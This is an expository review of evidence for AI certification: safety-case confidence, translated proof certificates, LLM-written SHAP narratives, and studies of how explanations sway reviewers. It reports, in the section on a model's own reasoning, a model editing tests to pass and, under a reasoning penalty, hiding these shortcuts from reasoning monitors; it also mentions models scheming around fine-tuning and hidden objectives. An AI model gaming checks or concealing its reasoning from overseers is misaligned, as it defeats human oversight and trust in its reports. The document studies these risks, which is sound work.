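Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The claim was that deploying the model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the argument relied partly on monitoring. The developer would detect any new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety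 case and one to switch off the model.

The three stages add up to seven days only if there is no delay between them, and Barrett and colleagues stated this as a warrant. They supported the last stage with a successful test of the emergency procedure and a warrant that the test was realistic. They then added the defeater that the company might not follow the procedure under pressure. An experienced business manager could probably judge that better than a machine-learning researcher.

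Barrett and colleagues made up plausible probabilities for the seven inputs. Multiplying them gave 20% confidence that the model would be offline in time, and summing the doubts gave zero. To reach 95%, each input would have to be about 99.3% certain, and these inputs covered only a small fragment of the full case. Because the probabilities were made up, the results don't apply to any real model, but they do show that high overall confidence requires near-certainty in each input. The inputs also weren't independent, since the same staff and budget might be responsible for all three stages.

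They also tried to get better probabilities by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies revised their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight published doubts about the cyberattack argument was valid. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, for the doubt that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%.

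The panel gave similar answers each time, which Barrett and colleagues treat as evidence for the method. But Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be repeatable too. They would also want evidence that the results change little when different people write acceptable arguments for the same system, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

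Assurance 2.0 also requires an estimate of the risk from each residual doubt, which was difficult here. The doubt was whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack in time, and nobody can say how much harm an attack will do before knowing what it is. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that the argument depends less on predicting the attack.

They still recommend the method for increasingly capable AI, because looking for doubts improves the safety case even if the final number is useless. Practitioners seem to share their scepticism about the number. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

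### Arguments for systems that change

The runway company knows what its detector is for and can keep using version 4. Lee and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose AI often have neither advantage. These developers discover what a system can do only after training it, and may have no correct answers to test it against. They also lack a common vocabulary, so two organisations may mean different things by a "robustness claim". Lee and colleagues classify claims and arguments, and provide templates for whole safety cases and reusable patterns for common problems.

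One pattern is for systems whose task has no correct answer. Lee and colleagues use the case of an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Experienced officials can disagree about which bid is best, so a developer might argue that the system is no worse than the officials who do the job now. That argument needs a warrant that the officials are good enough, and they note that the existing process was often never certified. A procurement manager could judge this warrant without knowing how the AI works.

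Another pattern deals with updates. Many companies build products on a supplier's language model, which the supplier can change without telling them. Such a safety case needs a claim that the model in use is still the one the company tested. Each update is then a defeater until the company repeats the tests that the update could affect.

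## How accurate are explanations written by language models?

Writing out every claim and warrant is slow. A language model can draft the text in seconds, but someone then has to check it. Merry and colleagues checked their AI-drafted explanation of the heart-risk model PREDICT by hand, which was manageable for 12 predictors. A company with thousands of proofs or predictions to explain would need software to check the explanations as well as write them. Such checking is easiest when the explanation restates something exact.

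### Proof certificates in English

A program that proves a property, or finds a violation of it, can output a certificate, a record of the result that other software can check. These certificates are unrelated to the ones that authorities issue. Few compliance officers could read a verification certificate. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, by Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) of the bank J.P. Morgan, describes a system that translates them into English. The paper's certificates concern financial procedures with 207 named states, such as SanctionsScreening. One kind of certificate lists a path by which a procedure can reach a given state. Another, called a lasso, lists a path that ends in a loop, which could show that an application can stay in review forever.

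They call an explanation faithful if someone could rebuild the certificate from the explanation alone. The system tests this in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the certificate C into an explanation.
2. A second network, which sees only the explanation, rebuilds a certificate C′.
3. An ordinary program lists the facts in C and C′ and compares them.

The program calculates two scores:

soundness = (facts in both C and C′) / (facts in C′)

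completeness = (facts in both C and C′) / (facts in C)

Suppose a certificate shows the path from application to identity check to sanctions screening to approval. Its four states and the three steps between them make seven facts. The explanation reads: "After an application, the bank checks the customer's identity and then approves the account." The second network would rebuild three states and two steps, but the step from identity check straight to approval is not in the original. Soundness is 4/5, or 80%, and completeness is 4/7, or 57%. Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound only if it leads to no wrong facts. This one rightly fails that test, because an auditor would conclude from it that the bank skips sanctions screening.

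The first network can copy names directly from the certificate. It chooses each word w with probability

P(w) = p × P_vocabulary(w) + (1 − p) × P_copy(w),

where p is close to 1 for ordinary English words and close to 0 for the names of states. This largely prevents it from misspelling or inventing a name.

On 420 test certificates, 90.0% of the explanations were sound. The researchers also tested four large language models, all since superseded, in 16 pairings, with one model writing the explanation and the other rebuilding the certificate. The best pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.1%. The language models misspelled names, dropped states from long lists and assigned states to the wrong part of the proof.

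The comparison favours the specialised system. It reached 90% by choosing among 37 settings, but only 61.7% with its best single setting. For the harder kinds of certificate, it tried all 37 and kept the explanation from which the second network recovered the most. The language models got one attempt each. The second network and the checking program also produced the final score, so the system was partly selecting explanations that would pass its own test.

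Of the 42 unsound explanations, 20 put a state in the wrong part of the proof, 14 left states out and 8 misdescribed the structure, for example by presenting a loop as the path that leads to it. Most contained a single wrong fact, which Rodriguez and colleagues call near-misses. But if an explanation says that an application passes through review once, an auditor will not learn from it that the application can stay there forever.

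The researchers regard 90% as a lower bound, because the second network makes mistakes on 3.6% of correct explanations. But it could also guess the right certificate from an ambiguous sentence, so the true figure might be lower. The two networks train together and could develop a private code. When the researchers shuffled the words of each explanation, soundness fell from 61.7% to 6.2%, which they take as ruling out such a code. The drop shows that the second network uses word order, but shuffling would also break a code made of words. The better protection is that the first network learned to imitate sentences written by experts, using a vocabulary of only 543 tokens.

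Even a perfect translation covers only what is in the certificate. For the runway detector's brightness proof, it would give the brightness range and the verdict, but not the reason a 10% range is enough or the fact that the aircraft runs a compressed version of the network.

### Explaining a failed check

Chip designers use proof tools too. When a proof fails, the tool outputs a trace of how the signals changed in each clock cycle, which can be very long. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain eight failures. They wrote down the correct answers in advance and counted an explanation as faithful only if it gave the right clock cycle, signal and kind of fault, and mentioned no signal without support in the trace.

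With a basic prompt, three of the eight explanations were faithful. The model always found the right signal and never invented one, but it got the cycle wrong four times and the kind of fault three times. In longer traces it sometimes pointed to when the signals first diverged instead of when the check failed. An improved prompt stated the failing cycle and described the kinds of fault more clearly. All six explanations tested with that prompt alone were faithful, and the other two became faithful once the researchers added hints about those cases.

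Stating the cycle is sensible because the tool already has that information, but it gives the model one of the answers. The hints are less useful in practice because someone has to understand a failure before writing a hint about it. The sample of eight failures is also very small.

A certifier will mostly receive proofs that succeeded, which leave no trace to explain. Some succeed for a trivial reason, like the proof that a detector never reports a runway in a black image. Krishnamurthy and colleagues look for such cases by planting faults in the chip design and testing whether the checks detect them. In six of seven designs, the checks detected at least 90% of the usable faults. A list of the faults the checks missed would probably help a reviewer more than a fluent paragraph about the proof.

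### From SHAP numbers to sentences

Most predictions come without a proof, so developers often start from SHAP instead. SHAP calculates how much each feature changes a prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

In an invented example, a model estimates the chance that an aircraft engine will fail its next inspection. Its average estimate is 10%. For one engine, the estimate is 35% given only that the oil runs hot, 5% given only that the engine is 12 years old, and 24% given both facts. Oil temperature adds 25 points if it is considered first and 19 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is the average, +22. Age subtracts 5 points if it is considered first and 11 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is −8. The average estimate plus the two SHAP values equals the model's prediction (10 + 22 − 8 = 24).

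A language model then receives these numbers, along with the engine's details, and writes a narrative. A correct sentence would be:

> The hot oil raised the estimate by 22 points, while the engine's age of 12 years lowered it by 8.

It might instead write:

> The oil is running hot, and at 12 years old the engine has had more time to wear, which raises the risk further.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) calls a statement like the second one a plausible falsehood, because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. A mechanic would probably accept it, but the correct sentence would make the mechanic ask why age lowers the risk. Perhaps the airline overhauls its engines after ten years, or perhaps the training data left out old engines that had already failed. A certifier would want to know which, but would have no reason to ask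 after reading the plausible falsehood.

### Errors that cluster

In their November 2026 study, Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models write narratives explaining 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education. Each narrative had to cover the three features with the largest SHAP values. A sixth model extracted what each narrative said about those features, and the researchers compared this with the original data. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

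They measured whether the narratives gave the right value for a feature (12 years), the right sign (age lowers the risk) and the right rank (oil temperature matters most):

| Model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
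| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Each narrative covers three features, so even at the best sign accuracy, up to about 4% of narratives contain a sign error. In 86% of sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models made this error on more than half of the helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it on 3%.

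The errors depended heavily on particular feature values. In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, having one to five years of experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving in every case. GPT-4o-mini wrote that it raised the risk in 37 of 39 cases, explaining that more experience goes with stability and commitment. Women in the sample were twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience, so the narratives about them were wrong more often. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct sign for the most important feature for 37% of the women and 70% of the men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees. Changing the stated age of the younger ones made almost no difference, because the model was reacting to their experience.

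Sometimes none of the top features supported the decision, and the models made up a reason. Two of them told students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties. GPT-4o-mini also told some students that poor health had hurt their chances, although its prompt stated that the prediction had not used health.

A good average is therefore weak evidence that a narrative is right for a particular person. If a troublesome feature value occurs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who reads 100 random narratives has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Generating narratives for every value of each important feature would be more effective and costs very little.

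### Having software revise the narratives

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that corrects its own drafts. One language model extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature from a narrative, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. Another copy of the language model then rewrites the narrative. The researchers deliberately started with the worst of four runs, in which the system classified 30 of 100 narratives as unfaithful. After two revisions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system still classified three as unfaithful.

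This simple version beat the more elaborate ones. Adding a critic that gave specific instructions for each correction left eight or nine unfaithful narratives. Adding an agent that improved the flow of the prose made the ranks less accurate on four of the five datasets. The most influential of several weak factors can have only a slight effect, but in one example that agent advised deleting "slightly" from a sentence about the most influential factor because the two seemed contradictory.

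The count of three may be too low. The system evaluates its own success, and He and Martens did not look for errors it had missed, partly because earlier work had found none. The system also accepts vague wording, so a narrative that uses "many" instead of a number cannot get the value wrong.

### A narrative for the intensive care unit

Medical narratives often combine SHAP with other sources. NEURON (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model explains each prediction using SHAP values, the patient's notes, a medical dictionary and a list of clinical thresholds.

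The narratives scored 0.807 out of 1 for overall quality, against 0.558 for a plain-text version of the SHAP values. Another language model gave these scores, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues have not yet asked clinicians to rate the narratives. The overall score is the average of four measures. Usefulness rose from 0.502 to 0.823, and how well the text helped a reader make sense of the case rose from 0.270 to 0.793. Accuracy, measured as faithfulness, hardly changed, from 0.753 to 0.761.

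The language model sometimes added information that was in none of its sources. A smaller model wrongly reported that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, even though the prompt explained how the data recorded the use of these drugs. The researchers therefore used ordinary code to write the sections on SHAP values and patient measurements, and left the language model to connect them. This keeps the model from handling the facts it is most likely to get wrong, as copying names from a proof certificate does.

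In the last paragraph of each narrative, the language model combines all the sources and is instructed not to mention SHAP. In one example, it attributes a patient's reduced urine output to poor blood flow to the kidneys. That explanation may be medically sound, but a certifier could not tell from the sentence whether the prediction depended on it.

### When SHAP is wrong about the model

He and Martens measure how faithful narratives are to SHAP and assume that SHAP is faithful to the model. If that assumption fails, a narrative can reproduce every SHAP value correctly and still misdescribe the model.

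In the engine example, SHAP requires an estimate from the model based only on the oil temperature. A common method is to fill in the age from other engines and average the resulting estimates. If only old engines run hot, this average includes estimates for hot new engines, which do not exist and so were absent from the training data. These estimates could have a large effect on the SHAP values, and a reader could not tell from the narrative.

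NEURON's results also show that SHAP values can be unstable even when they add up almost perfectly to the model's prediction. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed the inputs slightly, the list of top features overlapped with the original list by only 75% on average. A certifier needs a separate test of the SHAP values, such as changing the engine's age and checking how the estimate changes.

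### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. No table of correct values exists to check this reasoning against, even though it looks like an explanation that doesn't need SHAP. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does.

According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task, such as editing the tests when asked to fix a program. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

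In a training run with a penalty on visible reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any released model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

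The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Written reasoning can therefore be good evidence that a model did something wrong, but reasoning that mentions no wrongdoing is poor evidence that there was none. A certifier would need to know whether training had ever penalised the reasoning, which even the developer may not know if the penalty was accidental. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test that revealed it did not exist yet.

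### Descriptions of a model's internal state

Natural language autoencoders do not rely on what the model being explained writes. They pair two programs, one that turns the model's internal state into text and one that rebuilds the state from that text. In tests on three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this score measures the wrong thing. Suppose a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. If the link to apologetic words is enough to identify the state, the claim about what the model is preparing to do could be false without lowering the score. If the program had instead written that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only if the new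 words led to a different reconstruction.

Changing a model's internal state is a better test. When researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had not represented Texas, the answer probably would not have changed this way.

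The Anthropic researchers who developed the autoencoders know about much of this. They advise people to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. The method has had successes when used this way. For example, its descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. The critique's best reply is that hidden objectives, which certifiers would most like the method to find, are the hardest to confirm. Researchers know the right answer when they plant an objective in a test model, but not when they examine a model that is up for approval.

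The same weakness could affect translated proof certificates. Suppose a language model adds the sentence "This shows that no sanctioned customer can open an account" to a correct explanation. The sentence names no new state or step, so a second program could still rebuild the certificate perfectly, and the explanation would count as sound. A general-purpose language model might well write this sentence, and a compliance officer would remember it more than the rest of the explanation. J.P. Morgan's small network is unlikely to write it, because the network learned from fixed templates.

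## What makes reviewers and the public confident in a certificate?

A compliance officer who reads that no sanctioned customer can open an account will probably feel confident, even if nothing in the proof supports that claim. Felt confidence is how sure someone is that a system is safe enough, while justified confidence is how sure they should be, given the evidence. Ideally the two match, so that about 95% of the systems a reviewer is 95% sure about turn out to be safe enough.

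Reviewers can rarely find out whether their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of each system she approves, but only 95% of them are actually safe. After 20 approvals, she still has a 36% chance of never having approved an unsafe one, so she could learn little from a clean record. An unsafe system can also run for years without an accident. Researchers therefore mostly study how confident people feel, because they can ask people about it. Of the five studies described here, four rely on interviews or surveys and one is an experiment on fact-checking. Researchers did not watch anyone grant or refuse a certificate in any of these studies.

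### Fifteen experts on explanation tools

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 people who know about both AI certification and explainable AI (XAI), the field that produces heat maps, SHAP values and other model explanations. They found the participants through their own contacts and interviewed them between January and March 2024. All 15 were from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

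Several of the experts had used explanation tools successfully during development. One found errors in an image application, and another found bias in a text application. In a third project, the tools revealed new groupings in the data that made sense to domain experts. Developers can use an unreliable tool this way because they can investigate any heat map that looks suspicious, and a false alarm takes only an afternoon to rule out.

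Certifiers need assurance about the whole system, and many of the experts doubted that explanation tools could provide it. Some tools give different results when run again. Two tools may explain the same decision differently, with no way to tell which is right. For complex systems, the explanations can become too complicated to use. Almost all the experts agreed that nobody can really measure explainability, at least not without user studies, which makes it hard to set a pass mark. Many developers use SHAP because it is free and easy to use, but the experts who knew it doubted its reliability.

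Most of the experts still called explanation tools a "helpful asset", meaning one small piece of evidence alongside tests, formal verification and human inspectors. Fresz and colleagues report that three experts expected the tools to have a low impact on certification, three low to medium, eight medium and one medium to high. All five experts who actively research explainable AI expected at least a medium impact, while six of the other ten expected less. With so few people, this difference could be chance, but the researchers may also be a little too hopeful about their own field.

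These opinions are about model explanations. An expert who doubts that a heat map can support a certificate may still want a written argument that the test flights were representative.

### Wrong evidence that nobody intended

Two of the experts with the most certification experience said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct and assume that it matches the real product.

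Explanation tools make this assumption risky because they can lead an honest company to submit false evidence. Suppose an authority wants evidence that the runway detector relies on relevant parts of the image, and the company submits heat maps with the runway edges in red. If the tool tends to highlight edges whatever the network does, the heat maps are wrong, but neither the company nor the authority knows. A dishonest company could also manipulate its explanations, just as it could falsify a conventional test report.

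Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. The manufacturer could guarantee that its explanations are correct, which they think is hardly possible with current tools. Or the certifier could examine how the tool produced them, which requires detailed knowledge of AI that many certifiers lack.

The two experts' description probably doesn't fit every industry. Reviewers of aircraft software already check test reports against the project's other records. But there may be nothing to check a heat map against unless somebody runs a separate test of the network.

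Another expert named two assumptions that have long helped people trust conventional software. The "uniformity hypothesis" is that a test on one case covers similar cases. If an autopilot holds its course at 5,000 and 6,000 feet, a tester may assume it will at 5,500, because the same code handles all three. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that a skilled programmer's mistakes will be at least somewhat predictable. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, since it may treat two similar images very differently and nobody programmed its decisions. The expert pointed out that developers of conventional software seldom write these assumptions down. Some of the confidence in existing certificates therefore depends on reasons that reviewers may never have seen.

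### Nine practitioners on safety cases

Practitioners viewed safety cases more favorably in an older and even smaller study. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, including two software developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. The nine had worked on safety-critical systems for six to 25 years.

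The researchers then asked them to rate the benefits of safety cases from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety each averaged 3.86. The ability to argue for new kinds of system, for which no rules exist yet, averaged 3.71, and ease of understanding 3.14. (These averages suggest that only seven of the nine returned the survey.)

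One of the assessors described a safety case as a way for manufacturers to present their work to an outsider, "trying to convince them that it's safe and effective". A document written to convince can make readers more confident whether or not the system deserves it. But the assessor said a safety case also helps when something is wrong, because the assessor can point to the exact step in the argument and the manufacturer can see what the regulator wants. One of the analysts said that writing the argument down made him notice his own assumptions and ask whether he had evidence for them. This can make a system safer before any reviewer sees the document.

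The practitioners' biggest complaint was that large safety cases are hard to navigate. They also worried that manufacturers, who choose what to argue, could leave out a hazard because of confirmation bias or a conflict of interest. They rated this concern sixth among seven challenges, but still above 3 out of 5. Seven of the nine practitioners recommended a stronger safety analysis that involves more people, including external reviewers.

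Five of them also advised combining diagrams with text and tables. One analyst put small diagrams inside a written account that explained why each was there. This modestly supports narrative explanation, and it comes from people who knew the notations well, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether such explanation helped reviewers find more problems.

### What aviation professionals asked for

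*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a much larger survey by EASA, which closed in January 2024. The 231 respondents were aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it, about 80% of them in industry and 17% at national aviation authorities. They read eight invented cases and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7.

The overall average was 4.4, which is only slightly positive, since the middle of such a scale is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga writes. A large majority of respondents, 171 of them, rejected at least one case. Support for regulation was much stronger. When EASA asked whether situations that existing rules don't cover needed regulation, between 80% and 93% said yes. EASA was the respondents' first choice for overseeing the rules, though EASA also asked the questions, which may have influenced their answers.

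Trust had the lowest average of the three ratings, at 4.28, but this average combines different kinds of trust. In a case about monitoring pilots' heart and brain activity, respondents rated their trust that the data would stay private. In a case about landings, they rated their trust that the AI system would be at least as safe as human pilots. The average therefore does not measure how much aviation professionals trust AI to be safe.

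The landing case is the closest to certification. An AI system monitors the approach and automatically makes the aircraft climb away if it expects trouble, though the pilot can override it. Half of those who answered would accept the system and 34% would not. EASA asked the people who rejected it what would change their minds and whether they had other ethical concerns, and sorted the answers into 330 items:

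| Topic | Items |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 49 |
| Accountability | 35 |
| Testing | 30 |
| Explainability | 21 |

Explainability ranks well below oversight on the list. Berlenga counted some remarks about transparency under another heading, so the figure of 21 may be a little low. One respondent, who wrote "I need to have AI system certified", saw the certificate itself as a reason for confidence.

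All of these responses were about hypothetical systems. Many respondents heard about the survey through EASA's own AI community, so they were probably more interested in AI than the average pilot.

### Evidence next to the explanation

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) observed what people do when they have both an explanation and the evidence behind it. (The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the experiment.) Each of 208 online workers assessed eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as people invested in building it. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of these verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

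One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the system's certainty. A third saw only a sentence that restated the verdict and the percentage. After each decision, participants reported what they had based it on:

| Source of information | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence documents | 67.8% |
| AI explanation | 51.8% |
| AI verdict | 41.1% |
| AI certainty | 31.0% |
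| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

The figure for evidence was between 65% and 71% in all three groups. But the difference between evidence and explanation was not statistically significant in the group that read about the system's certainty.

People may misremember what they used, but their clicks roughly matched their reports. Overall, 64% opened both documents for every claim, including 83% of those without a real explanation and 55% and 57% of the other two groups. Only three people never opened any. So for some participants, the explanation partly replaced checking. In earlier studies, where people had to follow a link to another website, only 10% to 28% did so. An assessor might likewise look at a flight log more often if it is next to the sentence that relies on it.

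Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the AI's output successfully. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. Accepting more than a third of the wrong verdicts, with the evidence one click away, is also a high error rate for certification.

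The researchers had removed the source names and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants said it was hard to trust evidence without a source. Others tried to guess the source from the format or language, and some took statistics as a good sign. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", though no document named a source. A pilot who reads "3,000 images, 95% confidence" could also mistake the numbers for a sign of a reliable source.

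Participants who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more, and those who trusted it more tended to use the explanations, though both correlations are weak. If the pattern is real, a text that makes an assessor more trusting could also make the assessor check less. Another result on trust looks like an error. Participants with more trust followed the AI more often overall but less often within each group, even though the groups reported similar trust.

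The experiment is better evidence about laypeople than about assessors, who know the subject, have far more than two short documents to read, and have far longer than five minutes to read them.

### Different readers, different texts

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes an earlier study of 16 people with a stake in the nuclear industry. The researchers gave them scenarios, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things. This appears to be the interview study that Taylor, Jay and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022). Luckcuck and colleagues' paper describes the study's method but not the answers, so the study adds little to what is known about confidence, and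 the paper's own example is more helpful.

In the example, a robot patrols a store of nuclear waste and measures radiation. Its operator asks why it went to point C instead of point B, and the robot answers that there was an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector asks why it can't go to point X, which is too close to a waste drum. The robot tries out the instruction without moving and reports the rule that forbids going there. The operator wants to know if something is wrong now, while the inspector is checking whether the robot will obey its safety rules in future.

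The answer the inspector gets is unusually good evidence because the robot produces it by running its actual decision rules. But it still depends on the robot's map. If a drum is missing from the map, the robot may answer correctly about every other drum and then drive into that one. A neural network has no such list of rules to run.

Authorities need much more than answers like these. EASA suggests that they work out what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and form a group of safety, data, legal and other specialists. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a position paper from two pilots' associations, calls for explainable systems too, but also for "calibrated trust", training and full human control. Pilots have to decide what to do during a flight, so knowing the system's limits and how to take over is more useful to them than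 knowing its test history.

Three of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed complained that researchers assume everyone always wants a complete explanation. Physicians, for example, usually want one only in particular cases, and most users have little time for complicated ones. If doctors can call up an explanation when they need it, this fits with Delseny and colleagues' view that a doctor must understand why a model favoured a diagnosis.

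There is the least evidence about the public. The online workers judged claims, not certificates, and EASA's respondents were professionals. EASA planned a second survey for the general public. Until someone asks them, the last row of this table is mostly an educated guess:

| Reader | Decision | Useful contents |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation authority | Whether to certify the runway detector, and for which conditions | The full argument, its open doubts, the flight logs and access for an audit |
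| Pilot | Whether to rely on the detector during this approach | When not to use it, how it fails and how to take over |
| Doctor using a diagnostic system | Whether to accept this diagnosis | The main reasons for it, on request, and the patients for whom the system is unreliable |
| Person affected by a system | Whether to accept its use or complain | Who checked it, whether they were independent, its known limits and how to challenge a decision |

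A single text would be too long for the pilot or not detailed enough for the authority, but separate texts can contradict each other. If the certificate covers 12 airports and the pilot's card says only "summer daylight", a crew may use the detector at an airport the certificate doesn't cover. The assessor should therefore check the short texts against the full argument.

### How much an explanation should add

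Many of the other grounds for confidence help only in combination. An independent assessor has less reason to ignore a problem, but may still not recognise one. One of the 15 experts worried that members of standards committees may be too busy to keep up with explainable AI, and the same could easily be true of assessors. The first runway detector has no track record to support it. Human oversight can limit the harm from a failure if the crew notices the failure in time.

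An explanation adds surprisingly little confidence by itself. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the runway company's test flights included strong crosswinds, and then reads in the safety case that they did. If they had not, a careless company might still have written this half the time. The reviewer's confidence should rise to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

The reviewer then opens the flight log and finds the crosswinds. If a log would wrongly show them only 5% of the time, confidence should rise to

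0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.99.

The log alone would have given almost the same result. The numbers are invented, and methods for calculating real ones are unreliable, but the difference between a statement and a check does not depend on the exact values. The sentence is still useful, because without it the reviewer might not have thought to look for crosswinds in the log. Passengers can't ask for the log, so their confidence is justified only if someone independent has read it.

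## Do convincing explanations mislead the people who judge them?

An independent reader protects passengers only if that reader notices when a safety case is wrong. Researchers study a much smaller version of this task by giving people advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In several recent experiments, explanations led people to accept more of both.

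### More agreement, similar accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited online to make 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than a set income. For each case, they saw a short table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

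A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. (The text appeared word by word, to discourage people from skipping it.)

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and become less accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly across the four groups. People followed the AI slightly more often when they had an explanation, but only the neutral style produced a clear increase over the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive text had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerations put people off, and it slowed them down. An assessor who is wary of salesmanship could therefore still be misled by plain, sensible prose.

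An explanation can make people follow the AI more often without visibly changing their accuracy. Suppose 14 of the AI's 20 predictions are right, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow any of them. On average they gain 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 correct answers and lose 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, so accuracy rises by 0.4 answers out of 20, or 2 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss that. In the actual data, much of the extra agreement seems to have been with wrong predictions, which would make the gain even smaller. But Marusich and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

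A November experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), provides clearer figures. With the plainest presentation of the AI's advice, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With the richest, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. Because the advice was right three times out of four, overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, still below the 75% participants would have reached by always following it.

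The higher average should not reassure a certifier. A developer's safety case always recommends approval, so a more convincing one mostly pushes the assessor towards approving. If 75 of 100 systems are safe and an assessor follows the developers' recommendations at these rates, the assessor approves 51 safe systems and 14 unsafe ones with the plain presentation, and 58 safe and 16 unsafe with the rich one. The rich presentation makes the assessor right more often, but the assessor also approves two more unsafe systems.

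### A narrative that hid bad data

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narratives that score well for quality also improve decisions. Two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for lay readers as the judges, so the results are not direct evidence about people. A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and the same two language models turned its SHAP values into short narratives. In an earlier study, narratives of this kind scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

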